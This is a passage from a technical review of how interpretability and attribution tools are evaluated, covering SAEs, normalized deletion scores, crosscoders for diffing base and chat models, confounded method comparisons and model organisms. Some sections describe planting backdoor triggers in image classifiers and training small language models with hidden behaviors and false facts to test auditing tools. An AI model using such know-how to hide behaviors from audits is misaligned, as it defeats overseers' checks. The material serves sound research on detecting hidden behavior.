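Each network needed its own SAE, and their quality varied. Poor SAEs can't explain the foundation models' low scores, because the supervised networks had the least accurate SAEs. However, ranking the networks by variance explained nearly reverses their ranking by localizability, with a rank correlation of −0.77. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in ten. Every SAE used 38 active latents per image patch, and SigLIP's SAE might have matched the accuracy of ViT-B's with fewer.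 Nobody knows whether SigLIP's latents would then have been easier to understand.

The last column counts a latent as matched if its cosine similarity with any latent in an SAE with another seed is above 0.5, which is a loose standard. Leaving out the unmatched latents changed localizability by at most 0.033, and both supervised networks still scored highest, but CLIP's lead over SigLIP fell from 0.083 to 0.021. Participants never saw latents from the second set of SAEs, so the check does not show how much a network's score would change if researchers retrained its SAE.

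### Deletion scores with different limits

Attribution scores have the same problem at both ends of the scale. The standard Deletion score for language models is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define it for a text with *N* words as

AOPC = (1/*N*) × Σ [output on the full text − output after removing the first *i* words]

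where the sum runs over *i* from 1 to *N*. If the most important words go first, the output should drop early, so a high value is good. This version is called comprehensiveness. Sufficiency removes the least important words first, so a low value is good.

The limits are the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can give. Four small functions with inputs *a* to *d* show how much these limits can differ. Every input is 1, and each function outputs 1.

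| Network | Output | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.1*c* + 0.4*d* | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.1*b* + 0.7*c* + 0.2*d* | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.7(*a* or *b*) + 0.3(*c* or *d*) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.7(*a* and *b*) + 0.3(*c* and *d*) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

On network 1, the correct order gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. On network 2, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but network 2 gets the higher score because it relies mostly on one input. The worst possible explanation of network 4 even scores higher than the best possible explanation of network 3.

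Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that network and text:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

The correct order now scores 1 on all four networks. Rescaling also removes some differences between published definitions. For example, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes the step before any removal, where the drop is zero. Including that step lowers network 2's score from 0.90 to 0.72 but shrinks the limits by the same factor, so the normalized score doesn't change.

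Finding the exact limits means trying every order, and a 12-word text has 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues build up the order one word at a time and keep only the best few partial orders. Keeping five was enough on four of their five datasets, but the news dataset AG-News needed 1,000. With five, a 100-word text took about a minute on BERT, which has 110 million parameters and is tiny by current standards.

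They tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. The next table compares rankings before and after normalization using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if no pair changes order and 0 if half the pairs do.

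| Dataset | Networks, comprehensiveness | Networks, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changes the ranking of networks more than the ranking of methods. Edin and colleagues describe this as consistent across all datasets, but sufficiency on SNLI is an exception. For comprehensiveness, the effect on networks is modest on the three review datasets (Yelp, SST-2 and IMDB), where at most about 6% of pairs changed order, compared with about 38% on AG-News.

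The method rankings are stable largely because of the formula. For one network and one text, it rescales every method's score by the same two limits, so the order can't change. The order can change only when scores are averaged across texts, because rescaling gives more weight to texts whose limits are close together.

Normalized scores still don't separate the network from the tool. On Yelp, the best method had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT network and 0.44 on a RoBERTa network. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa network violates assumptions that most attribution methods make, such as the assumption that words contribute independently. If so, its low score reflects a weakness that most of these methods share.

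The upper limit also depends on how the researcher removes words or pixels, and the removal order that reaches it may do so because the network reacts oddly to unnatural inputs. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the search for such an order as an attribution method for images.

Normalization matters most when researchers alter a network and want to know how its explanations changed. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removes attention layers from language models and measures the effect on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are both calculated from changes in the network's confidence. If removing layers makes a network less confident, its confidence has less room to drop, so comprehensiveness can fall even if the explanations are just as faithful.

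### Ranking single patches

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, use ranks to avoid limits that depend on the size of the output. They divide an image into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time, and record how much the score for the correct class drops. They then sum the attribution map within each patch and calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops. The final score is the average correlation over all images.

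Doubling all of a network's class scores would double the drops but leave their ranks unchanged. A random map has an expected score of 0 on every network, and a map that ranks the patches perfectly scores 1.

However, equal limits don't make the task equally hard. On network 3 in the earlier table, deleting any single input changes nothing, because the other half of the "or" is still there. All four drops are zero, so there is no ranking to compare with. An image classifier with similar redundancy would have very small drops, and tiny errors in the map could change their order. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores combinations of patches.

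Deleting a patch also makes an image unlike any the network saw in training. To correct for this, they first train each network for another 30 epochs with one random patch set to zero in half of the images. The score therefore describes the retrained network, and they concede that retraining could change the network's behavior.

Their checks suggest that the change is moderate. Retraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images from 76.1% to 76.9% and, as intended, raised its accuracy with the most damaging patch deleted from 41.9% to 54.0%. It changed the probability ResNet-50 gave the correct class by 0.049 on average, more than a third of the average difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, an older network with a different architecture. For VGG-16, retraining changed this probability by 0.028.

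The rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.89. This correlation can't show whether retraining improved the test or changed what it measured, since either would reorder the methods. The choice of retraining seed barely affected the rankings, which had correlations of at least 0.996 across seeds.

Hesse and colleagues ran many of the same attribution methods on several networks, so the differences they found between networks don't depend on one tool. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and lower on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Scores also fell as ResNets got deeper, from 18 layers to 152.

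The highest score, 0.797, came from BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, using its own built-in maps. The best general method on ResNet-50 reached 0.25, but this comparison changes both the network and the tool. BagNet also adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so deleting one patch removes almost exactly the evidence that its map assigns to that patch. Retraining raised BagNet's accuracy by 4.2 points, the most of any network tested. The comparisons of outputs cover only ResNet-50 and VGG-16, not BagNet.

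### One dictionary for two networks

Researchers can fit one tool to two networks instead of fitting a separate tool to each. A crosscoder is an SAE with a single dictionary for both networks. Each latent has one activation *f* for a given text but two directions, one per network. The crosscoder reconstructs each network's activations by multiplying every latent's activation by its direction for that network and adding the results.

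A common use is to compare a base language model with the chat model that developers made from it by further training, called fine-tuning. If a latent's direction has length zero in the base model, the latent seems to be new in the chat model. The usual measure is

uniqueness = ½ × [1 + (chat length − base length) / (the larger of the two)]

A value of 0.5 means equal lengths, and researchers call latents above 0.9 "chat-only".

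Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these latents also exist in the base model. The cause is the original sparsity penalty, known as L1, which for each latent is proportional to

*f* × (base length + chat length)

The penalty can create false chat-only latents in two ways, one of which is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. In a simplified crosscoder with squared error, a penalty weight of 0.6 and *f* fixed at 1, training subtracts 0.3 from each length, leaving 0.7 and 0. The uniqueness is then 1, although the true contributions would give 0.85.

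The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder can replace one shared latent with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are active on the same texts. The reconstruction is the same, and so is the penalty, because *f* × base length + *f* × chat length equals the original sum. Training therefore does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active in different contexts, so some may reflect a real difference in how the two models use a concept.

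Their test for false chat-only latents is called latent scaling. It takes the latent's chat direction and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

β(base) = the value of β that minimizes Σ |β × *f* × chat direction − base activations|²

It does the same for the chat model and divides β(base) by β(chat). A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Running the test separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and its errors distinguishes the two causes. A shrunken latent's information is in the base model's errors, while a decoupled latent's information is in the reconstruction, where other latents represent it.

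The remedy is BatchTopK, which puts no penalty on lengths. It limits the number of active latents, so a split pair takes up two places where a shared latent takes up one. The table shows how many latents looked unique to the fine-tuned model and how many of those were false (a ratio above 0.6).

| Fine-tuned model | L1: unique | L1: false | BatchTopK: unique | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
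| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who counted chat-only latents in Gemma would have found 24 times as many with one penalty as with the other, on the same two networks. In the last two rows, BatchTopK has no false latents only because it has no unique latents.

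The 0.9 cutoff also makes BatchTopK miss real differences. When Minder and colleagues took BatchTopK's 3,176 most chat-specific latents on Gemma, instead of only the 134 above the cutoff, 301 had a ratio below 0.2, compared with only 13 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents.

Latent scaling could itself be wrong, so they also tested the latents causally. They added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured the remaining gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents with the highest uniqueness closed 50% of the gap near the start of answers, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, uniqueness did not identify the important latents, but latent scaling did. All the latents together closed 78% of the gap with either crosscoder. Both had captured about the same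 difference between the models, and only the labels "shared" and "unique" were unreliable.

BatchTopK is itself biased toward latents shared by both networks. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each network, for a total of 1.2, over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single network. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each network. On artificial data with 102 concepts that belonged to only one network, their version found more of these concepts than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, but usually with more false positives.

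They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, two networks from different developers. To check a latent without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one network's activations to the other's and used it to translate the latent's direction. They added the original direction to one network and the translated direction to the other, then had a language model rate how similarly the outputs changed. The changes were rated completely different more often for latents in the reserved parts than for the standard crosscoder's most unique latents. Both crosscoders had an automated interpretability score of 87.8% and explained 81.7% of the variance, so it would have been impossible to tell from these usual scores which one separated the networks better.

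With reserved parts, the researcher sets the number of unique latents in advance, so that number can't measure how different two networks are. A unique latent also doesn't mean that only one network has learned the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent in Qwen that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. They claim only that Llama has no matching direction, not that it hasn't learned about those narratives. The Qwen latent appeared in all five of their runs, and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four.

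The bias toward shared latents is most harmful when fine-tuning changes little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards reconstructing the difference between the two networks' activations. Across ten model organisms, this crosscoder consistently found latents that control the trained behavior, while earlier versions did not find latents with comparable effects. The new version therefore misses less, but these results don't show how many of its other latents falsely look unique to one network.

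Comparisons between very different architectures are harder to calibrate. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts network, which passes each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder found many more unique latents for the ordinary network, but only after the researchers had strengthened the setting for shared latents until the two groups separated clearly. Activation sizes also affect comparisons. Minder and colleagues noticed that the chat model's larger activations pushed even shared latents toward the chat end of the scale.

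Training a crosscoder on two copies of the same network would give a baseline for how many latents it falsely shows as unique to one network, since the copies have no real differences. The L1 penalty could allow such false latents even in this case, because when the networks are identical, the penalty is no higher for two separate latents that represent the same feature, one for each network, than for a single shared latent.

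## Which comparisons between methods were confounded?

Two tools applied to the same network can differ in more than the idea behind them. Earlier sections covered SAEs compared at different tokens and circuits of different sizes. Other comparisons have confounded the method with the layer it was applied to, the output it explained, how its maps were processed, how much effort researchers put into the competing method, or how sparse its dictionary was.

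### Maps from different layers

Grad-CAM is a popular attribution method for image classifiers. In these networks, each layer produces a stack of maps, or channels, that respond to different patterns. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's map by one number, the channel's average gradient, and adds up the results. Researchers usually apply it to the last layer that still has a spatial layout, whereas they usually trace Integrated Gradients back to the pixels. Grad-CAM therefore explains only the end of the network, where activations already represent objects rather than edges.

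Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, compared the methods at equal layers. To explain a later layer, they treated everything before it as fixed preprocessing and attributed the output to that layer's activations. Their test images were 2 × 2 grids of photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. For the class of one photograph,

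localization = positive attribution inside its cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1.

With each method at its usual layer, Grad-CAM localized far better than the pixel-level gradient methods, which put almost as much positive attribution outside the right cell as inside it. At the last layer, however, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient (the gradient multiplied by the input value) did about as well as Grad-CAM, and at the pixels, Grad-CAM's median score was below 0.25. So most of Grad-CAM's lead over these two methods came from the choice of layer. The layer did not explain every difference, since RISE, which averages over randomly masked images, localized poorly at every layer.

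*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), an extended study, found the same pattern in seven convolutional networks. The exception was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backward through the network by special rules and did well at every layer. But LRP localized poorly at the pixels when γ, a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions, was 0.01 or less. A high γ suits a test that counts only positive attribution, and Rao and colleagues suspect that it mostly carries the last layer's good localization back to the pixels. They left vision transformers for future work.

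### Pixels that cannot matter

Attribution outside the right cell can be correct. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the fur in one may raise the score for the breed in the other. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second test, DiFull, in which the other cells could not influence the score. They ran the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores. The score for the top left photograph then depended on that photograph alone. They put another photograph of the same class in the bottom right cell.

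Across 2,000 maps per method, the gradient methods scored close to 1 at every layer. Grad-CAM at its usual layer scored lower than it did on the ordinary grid because it highlighted both photographs of the class. It has only one weight per channel, so a channel that responds to butterfly wings highlights both butterflies. A map split evenly between the two would score 0.5.

The test exposes a real error in Grad-CAM, but passing it is weak evidence for the gradient methods. The gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero whatever the network has learned, so these methods would also pass on a network with random weights. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't show whether a map picks out the right pixels within a cell.

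Using the same layer for every method also removed a difference in smoothness. Maps from the last layer have a low resolution, so enlarging them to the size of the image blurs them. Blurring can raise the localization score a lot. Suppose the correct cell has two pixels with attributions of +3 and −1, and each of the other three cells has +2 and −2. The score is 3/(3 + 2 + 2 + 2), or 0.33. Averaging within each cell leaves +1 in the correct cell and 0 in the others, which gives a perfect score of 1.

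Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level maps to see how much this mattered. On the network VGG11, blurred Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM at its usual layer, even though Integrated Gradients explained the whole network. The two methods also succeeded and failed on the same images more often, with the rank correlation between their localization scores rising from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet18. The best blurs used kernels 129 to 257 pixels wide on cells 224 pixels wide, so they may suit this test better than they suit images with small objects.

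Blurring helped Input × Gradient much less on ResNet18, where the method's correlation with Grad-CAM never exceeded 0.18. Rao and colleagues suspected the cause was batch normalization, which recenters activations and so changes the signs of contributions. When they added batch normalization to a VGG11 network, blurring no longer improved results systematically.

### Which output, and which sign?

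Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, planted a known cause in the network instead of cutting connections. They trained image classifiers with a backdoor, which makes the network predict a chosen target class when a certain pattern, the trigger, is added to any image. An attribution method then ranks the pixels by their importance to that prediction, and the researchers restore the original values of the highest-ranked pixels. If the method has found the trigger, the network should stop predicting the target class. A second score, trigger recall, is the fraction of the trigger's pixels that are among those ranked highest.

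The results depended on two choices that papers often leave unstated. One is whether to explain the logit, which is the raw score for a class, or the probability calculated from all the logits. Consider an invented network with two classes, where *a* measures pointed ears and *b* measures fur:

- dog logit = 2*a* + 3*b*
- cat logit = 3*b*

The gradient of the dog logit is 2 for ears and 3 for fur, so fur looks more important. But the probability of "dog" depends only on the difference between the logits, which changes with ears and not with fur, so fur gets no credit. Both maps are correct for the output they explain. If one method explains logits and another explains probabilities, they may disagree entirely because of the choice of output.

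The other choice is whether to rank pixels by their signed attribution or by its absolute value. Suppose the target logit is −3*a* + *b*, and the trigger darkens pixel *a* from 1 to 0, which raises the logit by 3. The gradient is −3 for *a* and +1 for *b*. Signed values rank the trigger last, and absolute values rank it first. Integrated Gradients, starting from the clean image, multiplies −3 by the change of −1 and gets +3, so its signed values already rank the trigger first. (Starting from a black image, where *a* is also 0, it would give the trigger no credit at all.)

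Yang and colleagues measured both effects for nine methods on three image datasets. Absolute values improved all the gradient-based methods on every dataset but hardly changed Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM and its relative FullGrad tended to do better when explaining probabilities, and the integration-based methods when explaining logits. Yang and colleagues then fixed these settings for the main comparison:

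| Family | Output explained | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and FullGrad | Probability | Signed |
| Gradient-based, such as SmoothGrad | Logit | Absolute |
| Integration-based, such as Integrated Gradients | Logit | Signed |

With these settings, the gradient-based and integration-based families generally beat the Grad-CAM family. Gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10, and integration-based methods did best on a traffic sign dataset.

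This setup gives the families different settings, although Yang and colleagues call it consistent. They also chose the settings on the same datasets that they used for the final ranking, which favors families whose scores vary most with the settings. Choosing the settings on some backdoored networks and ranking the families on others would avoid this. Their finding that the choice of output matters less with more classes is also confounded, because the datasets with more classes differ in other ways, including image size.

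### How good was the baseline?

A new tool can look better than a simple one because nobody tried hard to improve the simple one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for SAEs and ordinary probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Unlike a probe, an SAE learns without labels, so comparing a single latent with a trained probe would confound the effect of the dictionary with the effect of supervision. To give the SAE side supervision too, they used the labels to pick the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained a probe on those latents.

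They used Gemma 2 9B's activations on 113 classification datasets. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, each with ten possible settings. To test whether adding SAE probes to these baselines helped, they selected the method with the best validation AUROC for each dataset and measured its AUROC on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

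With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding options can lower test performance because each one might do well on the validation data by luck. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

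An earlier study from Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used one dataset and took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while most probes read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how much the result depends on what the baseline can read:

| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
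| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever does better on validation data | Whichever does better on validation data | 8.7% |

The Anthropic study had also given its baseline the whole text, but by taking the highest value of each activation dimension. This works poorly because single dimensions usually have no meaning of their own. The stronger baseline in the last row learns which tokens to read. If *x*(*t*) is the activation vector at token *t*, its output is

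Σ *w*(*t*) × [*x*(*t*) · *v*], with weights *w* = softmax of *x*(*t*) · *q*

Training finds both *v*, the direction that indicates the property, and *q*, which determines how much each token counts.

Improving the baseline removed more than half of the apparent gain from reading the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues say they sampled 60 datasets for this experiment, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the drop may be only five datasets. They also mention a 2025 study in which heavily modified SAE probes beat baselines that read a single token, but that comparison has the same weakness as the second row of the table.

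Accuracy may also be the wrong test for a tool meant to reveal things nobody thought to label. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, one latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82 but was mostly active on punctuation. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the AI texts were more likely to end in a period. They then ran an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, was most active on punctuation. The probe could have revealed the dataset's flaw, but they already knew what to look for. A fair test of discovery would give each tool to people who don't know about the flaw and compare how often they find it.

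### Interpretability and steering at equal sparsity

SAEs are also used for steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to a network's activations to push its text toward a concept. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents steer better. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the automated score. To measure steering, they had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 on each of presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, then took the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

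Over all 90 SAEs, Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, so about 65% of pairs had the same order on both. But interpretability tends to fall as more latents are active per token. If steering also gets worse for a separate reason, the two scores will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Four invented SAEs show how:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Interpretability | Steering |
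|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| B | 50 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| C | 500 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| D | 500 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

Four of the six possible pairs have the same order on both scores and two have opposite orders, so the correlation is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. But at each level of sparsity, the more interpretable SAE steers worse.

Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation at each level of sparsity:

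| Active latents per token | 50 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 520 | 820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

The average is 0.165, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The correlation at 50 active latents would remain significant after correcting for six tests, so interpretability may well predict steering among the sparsest SAEs. There is little evidence that it does among the others.

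Some confounds remain after matching sparsity. Each group of 15 SAEs still mixes three language models, so a model that is easy both to describe and to steer would raise the correlation. Holding the model constant as well would leave five SAEs per group. The steering test also uses the description from the interpretability test as its target concept. A wrong description can therefore lower both scores, which makes the weak correlation more striking.

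Wang and colleagues next kept only latents that strongly change the network's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores roughly doubled, and the correlation between interpretability and steering over all SAEs fell to 0.08, not significantly different from zero. They conclude that interpretability does not predict steering among the most useful latents. However, the interpretability score was still based on each SAE's original sample of latents, not the selected ones. In a more direct test, they steered with only the 10% most interpretable latents. This changed the steering score by −35%, +10% and −19% on the three language models, compared with using all the latents.

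The preprint, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), compared interpretability with the percentage improvement from selecting latents and found a correlation of −0.07. The same gain is a larger percentage for SAEs that started with low scores, which tended to be less interpretable. The 2026 version uses the steering score itself, which removes this bias.

### A method or a package?

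A comparison can be fair even when the methods use different settings. A developer choosing a tool may not care whether Grad-CAM's results come from its formula or from its layer. It then makes sense to compare each method together with its usual layer, output and processing. This suits Grad-CAM because it fails when applied to the pixels.

Integrated Gradients isn't tied to the pixels in the same way, since it also works at the last layer and its pixel-level map is easy to blur. Comparing Grad-CAM at its best layer with an unblurred pixel-level map is therefore unfair even as a comparison of packages, because users of Integrated Gradients have better options. For a fair comparison, the packages must also do the same job. A last-layer map gives a coarse location and explains a small part of the network, so it can't replace a pixel-level map for someone who needs fine detail or wants to explain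 the whole computation.

Yang and colleagues' main ranking is best read as a comparison of methods combined with their settings, since each family has the settings that suit it. It can support the claim that one family, used in a certain way, finds triggers better than another, but not that integrating gradients is a better principle than averaging them.

For SAEs, the right comparison also depends on the claim. Suppose one architecture steers best with 50 active latents and another with 320. A developer choosing between them should compare them at those settings, provided both were tuned with equal effort and the final test uses data not used for tuning. A researcher who wants to know whether the architecture itself improves steering has to compare them at equal sparsity, preferably at several levels in case the result depends on the level.

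## Does the best tool on one network stay the best on another?

Researchers can match the layer, sparsity and tuning effort in a comparison and still pick a tool that performs worse than its rival on the next network. This happens when the difference in performance between the tools varies a lot from network to network compared with its average size.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, looked for such reversals among eight attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, LRP and Guided Backpropagation. They tested the methods on 13 combinations of image classifier and dataset, drawn from six convolutional architectures and four datasets (general photographs, satellite images, food and places). For each combination, they removed pixels in two orders, starting with either the most or the least important, and ranked the methods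 by the effect on the network's accuracy, which gave 26 rankings. They counted a rank correlation above 0.8 between two rankings as strong agreement.

| What changed | Comparisons | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, with the same dataset | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset, with the same architecture | 18 | 5 |
| Order of removal, with the same network | 9 | 0 |

LRP, for example, was the worst method on an Inception-v4 network trained on general photographs but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks trained on the same images.

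The threshold of 0.8 is demanding. If one of eight methods drops from first place to fifth and the others keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. A single unstable method could therefore produce many of the failures. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences, so methods that are almost tied can swap places by chance. The comparisons between datasets can't separate the effect of the images from the effect of the weights, because each network was trained and tested on the same dataset.

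Rankings changed much less within one training run. On a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the ranking after 200 epochs was almost the same as the rankings after 100 and 150, and only slightly different from the one after 50. But checkpoints from one run share their starting weights, so two separately trained ResNet-18 networks might agree less.

### One ranking from 26

Duan and colleagues combined the 26 rankings into a single score per method, called Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods *p* and *q*, they calculated the share *P* of cases in which *p* ranked higher. They then looked for scores κ that satisfy

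κ(*p*) − κ(*q*) = log[*P* / (1 − *P*)]

If one method beats another in 20 of 26 cases, its score should be higher by log(20/6), or about 1.2. Eight methods give 28 such equations, one per pair, but there are only eight scores, so the scores usually fit the equations approximately rather than exactly.

Input × Gradient scored highest at 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients at 2.07. With a gap of 0.25, Input × Gradient would beat Integrated Gradients in about 56% of cases. Deconvolution, an early relative of Guided Backpropagation, scored lowest at −3.97. It was 3.0 below the next-worst method and would lose to it in about 95% of cases. Someone with a similar network can safely avoid Deconvolution, but the choice between the top two methods depends on the network.

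Meta-Rank estimates how good each method is in general, but because it averages over cases, it doesn't show how the methods' relative performance changes from one case to another. The average also depends on the mix of cases, and 10 of the 26 use satellite images.

### Three behaviors and seven ways to train them

To test tools that search for hidden behavior, researchers need networks whose behavior they already know, so they use model organisms. These networks can also differ in how they were trained. The usual method is narrow fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning on data about one behavior. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warn that a network trained this way may represent the trained topic even where it is irrelevant. Slocum had found that networks with implanted false facts sometimes mentioned them in barely related conversations, which made an audit too easy.

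Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training method affects what tools find. They trained small networks to believe eight false facts about baking cakes, to favor Italian food, or to mention submarines whenever the topic was military. They used four kinds of training:

- *Transcripts:* the network imitates answers that show the behavior.
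- *Documents:* the network learns from texts, such as news articles, that contain the behavior indirectly.
- *Preference pairs:* each prompt has two answers, and training favors the one that shows the behavior.
- *Integrated training:* such pairs go into a general preference-training stage with about 378,000 examples, of which they make up less than 2.5%.

They used seven training methods, which drew on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. Applying each method to three behaviors and two base networks, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, gave 42 organisms. Repeating the cake training on OLMo with two other data orders added 14, and rebuilding five submarine networks from newly generated examples brought the total to 61.

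They then applied four tools to the difference between each organism's activations and those of a reference network without the behavior. An activation oracle described the difference in words. For steering, they added the difference to the organism's activations while it generated text. A language model that had not been told the behavior then tried to guess it from the oracle's description or the steered text. The logit lens passes the difference through the network's output layer, which turns it into probabilities for words. The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for changes in representation between layers. For both lenses, a judge that had been told the behavior picked out the relevant words, and the score was their total probability.

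### Matching the strength of the behavior

A network's habit of mentioning submarines is easier to detect if it appears in every military conversation than if it appears rarely, whatever the training method. Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured an expression rate, the share of answers to 435 relevant prompts that show the behavior. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the rates for each behavior were similar.

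The table shows the expression rates and logit lens scores of the OLMo networks. The scores come from whichever of the last two layers gave the higher value. (The study also used a middle layer, but its text and its table disagree about the results there.)

| Training | Cakes: rate | Cakes: lens | Italian food: rate | Italian food: lens | Submarines: rate | Submarines: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
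| Integrated | 30.6% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 0.27% | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 29.7% | 0.03% | 12.9% | 1.9% | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs, alone | 28.5% | 0.07% | 14.5% | 0.11% | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 29.0% | 0.01% | 9.2% | 0.01% | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, alone | 30.6% | 0.04% | 11.3% | 0.02% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 24.4% | 2.1% | 14.0% | 0.01% | excluded | excluded |
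| Documents, alone | 23.4% | 2.4% | 11.5% | 0.02% | excluded | excluded |

The submarine scores differ by a factor of 20, although the networks expressed the behavior at rates within six percentage points of each other. The network that expressed it most often had the lowest score, so the strength of the behavior can't explain the difference. A different training method had the highest score for each behavior. The order of the smallest scores means little, because many of them may be noise.

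Even neighboring layers can give opposite results. Training on transcripts alone gave the highest submarine score at the last layer (68.7%) but the lowest at the layer before it (0.3%).

Integrated training produced the lowest or nearly the lowest oracle and steering scores for every behavior on both base networks, which was the most consistent result. Other patterns were less consistent. Mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered oracle accuracy in two of eight comparisons on OLMo, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. The training methods ranked similarly on OLMo and Gemma for Italian food but quite differently for cakes.

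The four tools' scores are on different scales, so the study can't identify the best tool for each network. However, the tools rank the networks differently, which shows an interaction between tool and network.

Some of the differences between organisms could still come from chance in training. Szablewski and colleagues found similar results across three data orders, but they tested this only on cakes. That behavior was hard to detect with most methods, so most of its scores were near zero and had little room to vary.

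### Where the matching fell short

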